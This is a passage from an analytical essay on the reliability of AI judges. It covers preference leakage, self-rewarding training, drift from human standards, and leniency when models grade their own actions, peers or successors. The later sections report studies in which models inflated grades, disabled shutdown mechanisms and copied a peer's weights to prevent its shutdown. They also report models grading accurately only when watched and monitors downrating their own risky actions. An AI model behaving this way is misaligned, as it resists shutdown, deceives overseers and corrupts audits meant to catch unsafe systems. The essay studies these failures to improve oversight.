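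These runs don't measure self-preference, since the judges were separate models and each run had only one round. But in a comparison relevant to self-training, Yue and Vance also rewarded a model for giving the answer most of its own samples had given before training. This worked about as well as an answer key, except where the model was badly overconfident, and it preserved about nine in ten of the former-state capitals. A model can therefore supply its own training signal without starting a runaway loop, at least when that signal comes from the original model and stays fixed.

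### Judges that favor their own students

A habit can also pass from a judge to another model through training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied cases where one model writes training data for a "student" and a related model later judges the student. They call the resulting inflation of the student's scores *preference leakage*. It can arise when the writer and the judge are the same model, when one inherits from the other through training, or when they belong to the same model family.

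GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Separate copies of two student models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, were trained on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the students against each other.

To separate favoritism from merit, the team compared two judges' verdicts on the same students. Let $W(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$. The favoritism of judge $i$ toward its own student is

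$$\frac{W(i,i)-A_i}{A_i},\qquad A_i=\frac{W(i,i)+W(i,j)}{2},$$

and the preference leakage score is the average of this quantity for the two judges. If each judge gives its own student 60 percent of the wins and the other's student 40 percent, the score is 20 percent.

For the Mistral students, the score was 23.6 percent with GPT-4o and Gemini as the judges, 16.4 percent with Llama and Gemini, and −0.1 percent with GPT-4o and Llama. For the Qwen students, the scores for the same pairs were 27.9, 21.9 and 1.7 percent. All the large scores involve Gemini, so it may have been the only biased judge. If GPT-4o had split its verdicts evenly and Gemini had favored its own student by 75 percent to 25, the score for that pair would still be about 27 percent. Alternatively, GPT-4o and Llama may share tastes that cancel out when they are compared.

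The team then varied the relationship between the writer and the judge, using only the Mistral students from the GPT-4o and Gemini pairing:

| Relationship between data writer and judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, same prompts reused | 19.3% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
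| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The favoritism was almost as strong after an extra generation of training. It was much weaker between related models, though these figures come from a single pair of models.

The judges didn't seem to favor their students by recognizing them. Asked to identify their own students' answers, they did about as well as guessing, or worse. A small classifier trained for the purpose could tell the three students apart 82 percent of the time, so the answers did carry traces of their teachers. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini's students fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. (A newer Gemini model was the judge in this test.)

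The score also depended on how the students were trained. It was 23.6 percent for those trained to imitate a teacher's answers, but only 5.2 percent for those trained with DPO on a teacher's preferences between answers. Since DPO on a teacher's preferences is a form of AI feedback, this suggests that a single round of AI feedback passes on much less of a judge's preferences than imitating the judge's text does.

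Developers may combine imitation with reward training. Suppose imitating a teacher's answers raises the share of a student's answers with a closing offer from 1 to 30 percent, and the teacher then judges the student with $b/\beta=0.5$. One round of reward training adds 11 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for a student that started at 1 percent, because preference leakage has already made the closing offer more common.

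### Models that grade their own answers

Researchers first measured growing self-bias in *self-refinement*, which involves no training. A model writes an answer, criticizes it and rewrites it, keeping the new version only if it scores that version higher than the old one. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran ten such rounds with six models on translation, writing and math. They defined bias as the model's score for its own answer minus the score the answer deserved.

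On translations from Yoruba, which a graduate student marked on a 25-point scale, GPT-4's bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, though the translations had not measurably improved. In one example, the original was about mice that used to be diabetic, but GPT-4 first wrote that rats without diabetes had developed it. Two revisions later the error remained, but GPT-4 had raised its score for the translation from 11 points below perfect to perfect.

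Some of this growth comes from the procedure. If a model keeps a revision only when its own score goes up, the score can never fall, and even a judge with random errors would eventually overrate the surviving text. The experiment also didn't include other models' translations for comparison, so it can't distinguish self-preference from general leniency. It does show that repeated self-grading can raise scores without improving the work.

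Self-rewarding language models, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, are trained using such scores. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes a typical version. In each round, the model writes four answers to each of 5,000 prompts and scores them all. Its highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt become the preferred and rejected answers for DPO. If the updated model then writes and scores the answers in the next round, the habit and the model's preference for it can both get stronger.

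*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports the closest available test of that danger. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered grade-school math problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and trained on the results with DPO. The answers had to follow a format that suppressed written reasoning, which kept accuracy low. Training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed near 20 percent. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between acceptance and accuracy did not grow, so the judge's reward caused the gap to widen.

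Zhou then showed the model's wrong answers to other judges:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself (Qwen3-4B) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |

Every judge became easier to fool, which means much of the effect is unrelated to authorship. The increases were larger for the Qwen judges than for the others. This could be a sign of *family preference*, but it could also be because training against any judge should teach a model that judge's weaknesses, which related judges are likely to share. Gemma also had less room for an increase.

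The danger depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. When Zhou let the models reason in writing, 76 to 88 percent of their answers were correct at the start, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only 9 to 13 points. Making the judge commit to its own answer before assessing the given one also cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 72 to 1 percent.

Similar failures occur when the judge is a different model. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen models on math problems against frozen judges, with no penalty for drift from the starting model. None of the 12 pairings of model and judge improved accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, acceptance of the smaller model's answers rose from 57 to 91 percent while accuracy fell from 33 to 25 percent. With the 7-billion-parameter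 version, acceptance rose only from 47 to 58 percent and accuracy held steady. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were generally fooled less.

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) examines rewards that a model derives from its own confidence. Errors in these rewards built up over training, and in a controlled arithmetic test, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. The paper recommends making the reward depend less on the model's confidence.

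No experiment found from 2025 or 2026 isolates self-preference across training rounds. Zhou measured a judge's acceptance of wrong answers, and Roe and colleagues built the preference for the newest model into their data. To isolate it, an experiment could train one model on its own verdicts and a matched copy on those of an equally accurate, unrelated judge. After every round, it would compare each model's judgments of its own wrong answers with its judgments of another model's equally wrong ones, as in Roytburg and colleagues' stand-in test. If the gap between those judgments widened only for the self-judging model, its self-preference would be compounding.

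## Drift away from human standards

*Drift* is a growing gap between what the training signal rewards and what people would endorse. A model that reinforces its own habits may drift in this way, which would be harmful or at least suspicious, but it can also reinforce them without making its answers any worse for readers.

The gap has the same form as the DBG score. For generation $n$ of a model, let $s_n$ be the share of questions on which the training signal prefers the model's answer to a fixed older answer, and let $h_n$ be the share on which people do. Then

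$$g_n = s_n - h_n.$$

Drift is a gap from human standards that grows from one generation to the next, for example from 10 to 20 to 30 points, while a gap that stays at 10 points is a bias.

*PromptOps* (2026) uses the narrower term *judge drift* for when a judge that has not changed comes to agree less with the intended human policy because the cases it evaluates have changed. This can also happen in training, where every update changes the answers. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model that goes "stale" because it learned from the starting model's answers and the model in training no longer writes like that.

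### Three human standards

"What people would endorse" can mean immediate preference, which is the answer a rater picks after a quick reading. It can also mean the considered judgment of an expert who has time to think, or correctness, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The invented figures below show how these standards can give different results. Each percentage is the share of pairs in which a group prefers the new model's answer to the old one's.

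| Change in the answers | Training signal | Quick raters | Experts | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They end with an offer of more detail | 70% | 50% | 50% | Unchanged |
| They sound more confident | 70% | 70% | 35% | Slightly lower |
| They stop complimenting the user | 70% | 40% | 70% | Unchanged |

The closing offer is a harmless verbal habit, as OpenAI's goblins were at first. If the 20-point gap has grown over several generations, it counts as drift even though nobody is worse off, so the size of the gap doesn't measure the harm. I think the definition is right to include this case, because a signal that rewards something people don't care about no longer reflects their preferences.

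The confident style is more dangerous because quick raters like it as much as the judge does. A developer who consults only those raters will miss the 35-point gap between the judge and experts. Answers may also become less accurate, since deleting "probably" from an uncertain claim can make it false.

Raters who judge quickly enjoy being told that they asked a good question, so a signal that penalizes compliments seems to drift away from their standards. If the same raters agree on reflection that the compliments were empty and that they would rather do without them, they have accepted a change of standard, and the change should not be counted as drift. The acceptance has to come from reflection. Raters who have read mostly AI prose for three years may accept its style simply because they are used to it.

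### The argument for drift

The argument has four premises. Developers replace human verdicts with AI verdicts. The AI verdicts err in a consistent direction, so the errors don't average out. Later judges learn from earlier judges' verdicts, which carries the error forward and adds to it. Human checks become too rare, or too influenced by AI, for anyone to notice the drift.

The first two premises imply only a bias in the training signal. The gap with human standards can grow if the answers change or training is repeated, and the last premise explains why nobody would correct it.

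### How far AI verdicts have replaced human ones

Some methods use no human verdicts. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a reward that needs no human preference labels, reference answers or separately trained reward model. The framework uses only the prompts to produce rubrics and small programs that check explicit constraints. A program that counts words doesn't judge prose style, but no person chose word count as the thing to check.

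The best objection to the premise is that large developers mostly train on a mix of reward signals. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes one such mix in unusual detail. For math, code and similar tasks, the reward comes largely from answer keys and unit tests. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 writes several answers and then, acting as a critic, compares them in pairs against written rubrics.

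Three things tie this *self-critique reward* to human standards. Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot trained the critic on public and in-house preference data. People also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating the critic on K2's attempts at checkable tasks, so that the critic's standards would develop "in lockstep" with the model.

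Each of these anchors constrains the critic only partly. The preference data shapes the critic at the start, but training can wear that influence away. Some rubrics are mandatory, but K2 may weigh the others against what the report calls its internal priors. Practice on math problems can teach a critic to spot a false step, but it does little to teach it whether an answer should open with a compliment. The penalty in K2's training objective also measures distance from the previous version of the model, not from the original, which allows habits to compound. Moonshot adds a separate loss on hand-selected examples, mainly to stop the model from forgetting them, and this should limit the drift somewhat.

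The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) extends the method to coding agents, search agents and other tools. Its model judges supplement verified rewards by grading qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and visual appeal. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics to keep the model from overfitting to one preference signal. This should reduce the effect of a quirk in one rubric, but if the same judge applies all of them, its preferences can affect every score.

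DeepSeek, another Chinese company, seems to have combined the two roles more closely. According to *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a set of unofficial notes, the model being trained is also the reward model for tasks that are hard to verify, and training improves its writing and judging together. Better judging could make the reward more accurate, but a reward model that changes with the model being trained can't serve as a fixed point of comparison.

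Even mathematical training can depend on AI judgment. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes how a team trained one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models to write proofs, which have to be read because an answer key can't verify them. A DeepSeek model graded the attempts, and the team kept the 9,597 problems that Nemotron solved in one to three of four attempts. GPT-5.5 then judged progress on 133 separate problems. The team dropped the part of the reward that came from the model's analysis of its own proofs.

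So the premise holds for some parts of training, especially open-ended writing, but not for parts with answer keys. A departure from human standards would also be hardest to prove in the open-ended parts.

### Whether AI feedback errs more than people do

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, treats AI verdicts as estimates of human preferences and calls the effect of the verdicts' bias on later learning a key question. The models' shared preference for AI-written text is evidence that some of their errors are consistent.

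Early comparisons, however, found little difference between training on AI feedback and training on human feedback. Lee and colleagues at Google trained small PaLM 2 models on either human preferences or those of a larger PaLM 2 model, then had people rank the answers. On summaries, people preferred the AI-feedback model to a baseline with neither kind of training 71 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the human-feedback model. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63 and 64 percent. When people compared the two trained models directly, the AI-feedback model won 50 percent of the time on summaries and 52 percent on dialogue. Neither result differed significantly from an even split.

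People rated 88 percent of the AI-feedback model's answers harmless, compared with 76 percent for the human-feedback model and 64 percent for the baseline. However, a model can raise this score by refusing more often, and the measure doesn't penalize unhelpful refusals.

Lee and colleagues also tested a case much closer to self-judgment, in which the judge for helpful dialogue was the same model that was about to be trained. It scored answers directly from 1 to 10. People preferred the trained model to the baseline 66 percent of the time, so a model can evidently learn something people like from the judgment it had before training.

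These results are evidence against any claim that AI feedback quickly ruins a model, but they are much weaker evidence about drift. An even split can hide opposite differences, such as clearer prose but more factual errors. Each experiment produced one trained model, rather than a series in which each model supplied feedback for the next. The test for summaries and helpfulness was immediate preference, the standard most likely to miss a confident style that experts distrust.

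The better objection to the premise is that human raters also make consistent errors. They tend to like flattery and can be swayed by length. Lee and colleagues found that training on human feedback and training on AI feedback both produced longer answers. After they controlled for length, both methods still beat the baseline on summaries and dialogue, but neither showed a meaningful improvement on a dataset of human preferences collected from online posts.

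The effect of replacing human raters with an AI judge therefore depends on the difference between their errors. Suppose the judge's bias toward bulleted answers adds 0.4 to the log odds of choosing one, and the raters' bias adds 0.3. Replacing the raters increases the bias by only 0.1. If raters add 0.6 for answers containing a compliment and the judge adds 0.1, replacing the raters moves training closer to considered judgment.

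Moonshot's rubrics forbid K2 to begin with praise for the user or the question, and they penalize flattery generally. But Moonshot warns that the same rubrics may favor answers that sound confident, even when the subject is ambiguous, because they reward a single decisive recommendation and penalize phrases such as "I might be wrong". It therefore expects that K2 may sometimes overstate its certainty. This problem comes partly from instructions that people chose, so replacing the AI judge with a human who followed the same rubrics might not help.

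### When later judges learn from earlier ones

The training of Kimi K2.5 is a modest real example of the third premise. Kimi K2 checked some of the answers to visual puzzles used in that training, so one model generation's judgments helped shape the next. Whether this makes errors grow depends on what happens to the human data.

*Model collapse* is the deterioration of models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares discarding the old data in each round with keeping it and adding new data. In simple linear models, the error grows without limit if the old data is discarded, but stays below a fairly small constant if it is kept. If the dataset grows every round but contains only synthetic data, the error still grows without limit, though more slowly.

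That research concerns models that imitate data, not judges, but a small calculation carries the contrast over. Let $b_n$ be the bias of judge $n$. Each judge learns the average bias in its training labels and adds one point of its own in the same direction. Human labels have no bias in this example. If every judge learns only from its predecessor, then $b_n=n$. If developers keep all earlier labels and add an equal-sized batch each generation, then

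$$b_n = 1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\cdots+\frac{1}{n}.$$

If people supply a share $f$ of the new labels in each round and the previous judge supplies the rest, then $b_n=(1-(1-f)^n)/f$, which never exceeds $1/f$.

| Generation | Last judge's labels only | All earlier labels kept | 10% fresh human labels | 50% fresh human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
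| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 4.5 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Keeping the old labels is effective, but it doesn't give the fixed limit found in the linear models. Under the second premise, each judge's new error always points the same way, so $b_n$ keeps growing, though slowly. If the new errors were random instead, accumulation would hold the variance of $b_n$ below about 1.64 times that of a single judge's new error.

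Researchers disagree about how much human data is needed to prevent model collapse. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) notes that replacement removes all the real data after one round, whereas accumulation lets its share fall gradually toward zero. It quotes an opposing view that models deteriorate unless nearly all of the synthetic data is eventually removed, and replies that a steady share of real data can be enough to prevent collapse without being necessary. In the calculation above, human labels make up only a tenth of the accumulated data by generation 10 but still have a large effect on the result.

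Fresh human labels can keep AI judgments tied to human standards on new answers, which old labels don't cover. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses human preferences as the main reward for training a model to write grading rubrics, with an AI quality score as a supplement. On held-out pairs, rubrics from a model trained on the human reward alone picked the report that people preferred about 65 percent of the time, which is better than chance but still a weak match to human preferences.

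A small number of human labels can also correct a large number of AI labels, an approach that the statistical survey discusses. Suppose an AI judge prefers the bulleted answer in 60 percent of 10,000 pairs. People read a random 400 of those pairs and prefer the bulleted answer in 51 percent, while the judge prefers it in 60 percent of the same 400. The developer can subtract the 9-point difference from the judge's overall rate. With 400 pairs, the correction is uncertain by about 5 points either way, and it covers only the property that someone thought to measure.

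Written principles are the remaining way to keep a judge tied to human standards, since the judge can change without its instructions changing. *Open Rubric System* (2026) keeps its general principles in a plain-text document and leaves the judge model unmodified, but an automated process refines the document. The text ties the judge to people's standards only if people control the edits, and even then the judge has to interpret words like "clear" and "helpful".

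### Whether people would notice

Human checks can fail even when developers carry them out. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) shows that changes to a rubric can leave a judge's agreement with a benchmark intact while shifting its preferences on other tasks, and that models trained with the judge inherit the shift.

A check based on human judgment can still depend on a model. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) learns rubrics from comments that experts write in the margins of documents, which is a sensible way to capture considered judgment. In one example, the learned rubric for research proposals had nine items and covered finer points than the initial one. But the paper used an AI judge to test whether the learned rubrics covered the important criteria, by comparing them with reference rubrics. Coverage improved in five of six domains by that judge's scoring, but if the judge undervalued some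 expert concern, the test could miss that a rubric left it out.

The objection to the fourth premise is that this drift is not inevitable. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a person and an LLM judge label each sampled conversation independently. The label stands if they agree; otherwise, another reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, then decides. The team uses the results to update the reference sets on which it tests both the judges and the human raters.

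Independent labeling matters more here than the final decision on disagreements, because it also covers cases on which AI judges would all agree. The reviewer who settles disagreements is more easily influenced than the independent labelers, because an AI judge's fluent explanation may persuade even when it is wrong. A cautious developer could have reviewers settle some disagreements without seeing the explanation and compare the results.

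Public votes are another check. Moonshot reports that K2 ranked fifth on Chatbot Arena in July 2025, after more than 3,000 blind votes. The votes are good evidence that users liked K2's answers, but they can't show whether its critic's judgments moved further from people's during training. They also record immediate preference, so an overconfident answer may win.

### Measuring drift

Measuring drift would require a panel of people that stays the same across model generations and whose verdicts never enter training. The panel would compare each new model's answers with the same stored answers from an old model, on prompts that are also kept out of training. Developers would record the training signal's verdict on every pair, so that $g_n$ compares the signal and the panel on the same pairs.

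The panel would need a separate part for each standard. Ordinary users would give quick preferences. Experts would have time and sources but no AI assistance. A set of questions with known answers would measure correctness. For disputed changes, such as the loss of compliments, panel members could decide again after reading human-written arguments for both sides.

The panel's taste can also change while its membership stays the same. Each round should therefore repeat some old pairs without telling the panel. If the verdicts on those pairs change, the panel's taste has changed, and the developer should not attribute the difference to the model. Replacements for departing members should serve alongside them for a round or two.

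The required sample sizes are manageable. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, people and the gold judges disagreed on about a quarter of pairs. At that rate, a panel would need roughly 1,600 independent pairs per generation to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point increase in the gap, and about 400 for a 10-point increase. Each standard needs its own sample, and the main expense is expert time.

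To attribute any growth in the gap to AI feedback, the developer would also need to train a second line of models in the same way on fresh human ratings. The gap could grow in that line too, because human ratings are also an imperfect reward. Growth would be evidence against the AI judge only if it were faster in the AI-feedback line.

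## Leniency when models assess themselves, their peers and their successors

Judges grade actions as well as text. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a bug might fix it but also give itself administrator rights that nobody authorized. A judge then rates the risk of that action from 0 to 10. If the rating is too low, an unsafe agent may keep running, or an unsafe model may pass its pre-release audit.

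A model judging an agent's action may be lenient because it took the same action itself a moment earlier, because the prompt says the agent is a related model, or because it has read that a bad grade will shut the agent down. Researchers have tested each of these circumstances by changing it while keeping the action fixed, so the action's merit can't explain any difference in the grades. A judge may also be lenient without any such cue, because it shares the agent's assumptions about what is acceptable. This kind of leniency is the hardest to measure, and it matters most when a developer's older models audit its newer ones.

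### Reviewing one's own last step

Coding agents often review their own changes before a person accepts them. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models rate an action more favorably when the conversation implies that they took it. In the baseline, the action appeared in the user's message at the start of a new conversation. In the self-attributed versions, it appeared in the model's previous turn or in the same turn as the rating. *Self-attribution bias* is how much more favorably the model rates the action in these versions than in the baseline.

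The team tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one task, models wrote patches for real software problems, and test suites showed which patches worked. In another, the team planted code comments asking for insecure practices, such as unsafe handling of database queries, and kept only the patches in which the model had complied. A good reviewer should approve none of those patches. In one setting, self-attribution made approval five times as likely.

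This leniency is hard to correct because it raised the ratings of failing patches more than those of working ones, and a stricter threshold can't undo that. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in the baseline format, its ratings had an AUROC of 0.99. This is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in GPT-5's previous turn and to 0.89 when it was in the same turn, so the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from about 1 percent to 11 percent. If every patch had gained equally, the AUROC would not have changed, and a developer could have compensated by requiring a higher rating.

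In a simulation where an assistant could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a genuine leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline, but 0 when the leak was in its own turn. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

The same model rated the same action both times, so a blind spot about the code can't explain these differences. The stated author also explains little. When the team kept the baseline format and changed only whether the prompt credited the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody, a model's average ratings mostly stayed within half a point of one another.

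The inflation in ratings depended on where the action appeared in the conversation and whether the model had really produced it. Claude Sonnet 4 kept an AUROC of 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's patches in the self-attributed formats. That comparison changes both the rater and its relationship to the writer, but the team also had models rate one another's patches in many combinations, and the inflation was concentrated where the rater and the writer were the same model.

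Khullar and colleagues compare the effect to commitment in people, who tend to defend a choice because they made it. Familiarity could produce the same pattern. A model's own patch may be easier for it to predict right after the request that led to it than in a new message, so the same text can have a different perplexity in the two formats. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

Results were mixed when models rated material they hadn't written. On one set of ethical scenarios, presenting the text as the model's own made seven of the ten models harsher on average, by as much as 2.4 points for Gemma 3 27B. The other three became more lenient, by at most 0.7 points. On 200 prewritten computer-use scenarios, some models rated risky actions as safer when the actions appeared to be their own.

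A developer who tests a monitor only on a fixed set of actions from other sources could therefore miss the bias. Changing Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget had no consistent effect, so extra reasoning is not a dependable remedy. The reliable remedy is to move the action into a new conversation, though this takes more computation than a follow-up question, which can reuse computation from the original task.

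Anthropic's behavioral audit uses a separate judge that reads the finished transcript, so this bias is mainly a risk when agents check their own work. Khullar and colleagues did not test long working sessions, where the bias could be larger or smaller.

### When a bad grade shuts down another model

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) studies leniency that depends on the consequences of a grade. A model called the critic works for a fictional company and evaluates another AI agent, its peer. If the critic grades accurately, the company shuts the peer down. Nobody tells the critic to prevent this.

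An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, describes the two scenarios in which the critic can protect its peer by misgrading it. In one, the critic summarizes a year of the peer's financial results and assigns a grade from A to C. The figures show steady losses, which require a C under the company's guidelines, and a C leads to the peer's shutdown. In the other, the critic scores 20 of the peer's outputs against a benchmark. The company retires any agent that scores below a threshold, and the researchers chose outputs that fall below it. The critic learns about its past work with the peer from a company file or a stored memory, either of which includes a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

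All eight models in the original study, from six developers, protected their peers in some way, and did so more when their past relationship with the peer was good. Besides inflating scores, models tampered with shutdown settings and copied a peer's weights to other servers. The paper's highest rate, 99 percent, is for disabling a shutdown mechanism, not for inflating grades. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, gives the figure as 99.7 percent, for Gemini 3 Flash.

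The trust score is the most useful control for the grading scenarios. The peer's outputs and the threshold are the same whether the trust score is 9.5 or 2.1, so a critic that was merely bad at grading should misgrade equally often at both scores. Misgrading rates are also measured against a baseline, which should remove ordinary errors.

The models' written reasoning supports this interpretation. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Pro wrote elaborate technical justifications for marking wrong answers as correct, and reasoned that this would raise the peer's score above the threshold.

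In another scenario, some critics graded accurately only when told they were being monitored. An announced accuracy test could therefore give a developer false confidence in a judge.

The replication covered five of the eight models, with 50 runs per condition. It confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios but not its size. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original rates, while some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with an unchanged set-up. Both teams relied on another model, GPT-4.1-mini, to extract the critics' final scores, although the replication team checked 50 transcripts by hand.

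The replication's most informative addition was a condition with the same history and task in which the critic graded a human employee, whom the company would fire for a low score. Across four models, critics did not protect the AI agent significantly more than the person. This suggests that the leniency is a response to the harm a bad grade would cause rather than loyalty to other AI systems. However, the test could have missed a moderate preference for AI peers, because with 50 runs in each condition, two rates near 50 percent have to differ by about 20 percentage points to be significantly different.

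If a judge is lenient because of the consequences of its verdict, using a judge from another company won't necessarily remove the leniency. A better precaution is to leave the consequences out of the judge's instructions, though a capable judge might still guess that a safety audit affects a model's release.

One objection is that the scenarios are artificial. Potter and colleagues list possible explanations including role-play, imitation of patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a genuine preference for preserving other models. Kahn also describes Google DeepMind research on earlier experiments in which models resisted their own shutdown. Much of the resistance came from prompts that stressed the importance of the assigned goal, and it almost disappeared without that language. Dawn Song, who led the peer study, told Kahn that her team's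 prompts contained no such language.

Her reply addresses goal-stressing prompts but does not answer the charge of role-play. A record that rates an AI agent's trust in a colleague at 9.5 out of 10 is unusual in evaluation materials and may suggest a story about loyalty. The research group accepts part of this point. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) uses "peer-preservation" only to describe behavior and does not claim that models have genuine intent. A grade is still inflated if the critic raised it because it was playing a loyal colleague, but the rates may not carry over to ordinary audits, where the judge usually has no history with the target and reads nothing about the target's deletion.

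Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task instead of misgrading. It called the shutdown unethical and wrote that its peer deserved an appeal. Refusals like this can obstruct an evaluation, but the people running it can notice them more easily than inflated scores, which look like honest ones.

### Telling a judge that Claude wrote the transcript

In a release audit, the judge has never worked with the model whose conduct it assesses, but it may still favor that model if it is told or infers that the two are related. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the risk that Claude could "intentionally or accidentally, collude with the target model" and reports a test for one form of this risk.

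The test used synthetic transcripts of an AI agent at work. In some, the agent did something unacceptable, such as expanding its own permissions or misleading the user. Each Claude model under test read that the agent was either Claude or another leading model, then scored how safely the agent had behaved. Anthropic had actually generated all the transcripts with a small Claude model that was not under test, so that no model would judge its own writing.

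Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient when Claude's name appeared in the transcript, especially if its instructions included a reminder that it was Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticeably favored Claude in three of the four versions of the test. For Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. For what was apparently an earlier version of Mythos Preview, it was less than 0.1 points and not significantly different from zero.

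An average shift below 0.2 points is small, but it could include a few very large shifts, which matter at least as much as the average for a safety monitor. If the label raised the score from 0 to 9 in one transcript out of 50 and changed nothing else, the average shift would be 0.18. Claude Opus 4's ratings of leaked documents show that reversals this large can happen, although those reversals had a different cause.

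If an audit favors every Claude model equally, the bias doesn't change how Claude models rank against one another, but it does affect comparisons with other companies' models and checks of a score against a fixed limit.

The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 has no separate section on self-preference. In its section on the reliability of the alignment assessment, Anthropic covers analyses of the model's internals and *sandbagging* (deliberately performing below one's ability). The lack of a separate section doesn't establish that the company stopped testing for self-preference.

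In a second test of labels, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used a tool for generating evaluations to give 16 models tasks in which a neutral judge should have no favorite. The work, *Bloom*, was published on Anthropic's alignment research blog. For example, a model might have to choose the best of several research abstracts of about the same quality after being told that one was its own. Claude Opus 4.1 created the scenarios and scored each response for self-preference from 1 to 10, with 7 or more counting as biased.

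In a closer study of four Claude models, Gupta and colleagues reproduced the ranking from an earlier Anthropic test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every variation, but the order of the other three models was much less stable and depended on how much reasoning the evaluator used. The test also uses Claude to judge whether Claude favored itself, so a lenient evaluator could make every Claude model look fairer than it is without changing their ranking.

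More reasoning reduced self-preference in Claude Sonnet 4, with the largest drop between the medium and high settings. This was because the model more often pointed out the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own work, not because it chose more evenly among the options. In contrast, Khullar and colleagues found that extra reasoning did not consistently help the same model when the action it was judging appeared in its own turn. The difference is probably that a label makes the conflict explicit, so the model can reason about it, while the layout of a conversation is easier to overlook.

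The same visibility makes label tests easy to recognize. Sonnet 4.5 tended to show less self-preference when it showed signs of knowing it was being evaluated. Removing the responses with the clearest signs of this awareness or of other flaws, such as unrealistic scenarios, slightly increased the measured bias. A model may therefore appear fair on a label test partly because it recognizes the test.

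### Favor that needs no label

A label test changes the name on a transcript but not the writing or reasoning. It therefore provides little evidence about how a judge treats a real successor, whose transcripts may resemble the judge's own writing throughout.

This gap matters for another assessment in the Mythos Preview card, which measured how well four Claude models followed the company's constitution. An investigator model created about 1,000 conversations per model. A version of Opus 4.6 without the usual safeguards then scored the conversations on 15 dimensions, from −3 for a clear violation to +3 for full compliance. Mythos Preview beat the three earlier models on eight dimensions, including the overall one, and was statistically tied with the next-best model on the other seven.

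Anthropic acknowledges that a model that reasons like its grader may receive better scores for reasons unrelated to the constitution. It doesn't consider this a large factor, citing the self-preference test in the Opus 4.6 card. If that test had the same design as the later one, it shows that the name "Claude" has little effect on Opus 4.6's scores, but not how Opus 4.6 scores reasoning that resembles its own.

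The results provide some evidence in Anthropic's favor. Opus 4.6 was one of the four models it graded, yet it gave Mythos Preview higher scores overall. Simple self-preference would have favored Opus 4.6. But a successor's answers can match a judge's preferences better than the judge's own answers do, particularly if similar judges helped train the successor. In Zhou's math experiments, training against a judge's verdicts made wrong answers more acceptable to that judge and to related ones. Anthropic describes the constitution graders as specific enough to supply a direct training signal. If it used them or similar graders that way, high scores would be weaker evidence of good conduct.

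Bias can also enter before the judge gives a score. In an interactive audit, an investigator model decides which suspicious answers to pursue. It might accept an explanation that it would also have given, but question the same behavior more closely when the explanation is unfamiliar. The transcript would then look clean, and the judge could score it accurately without noticing what the investigator had missed.

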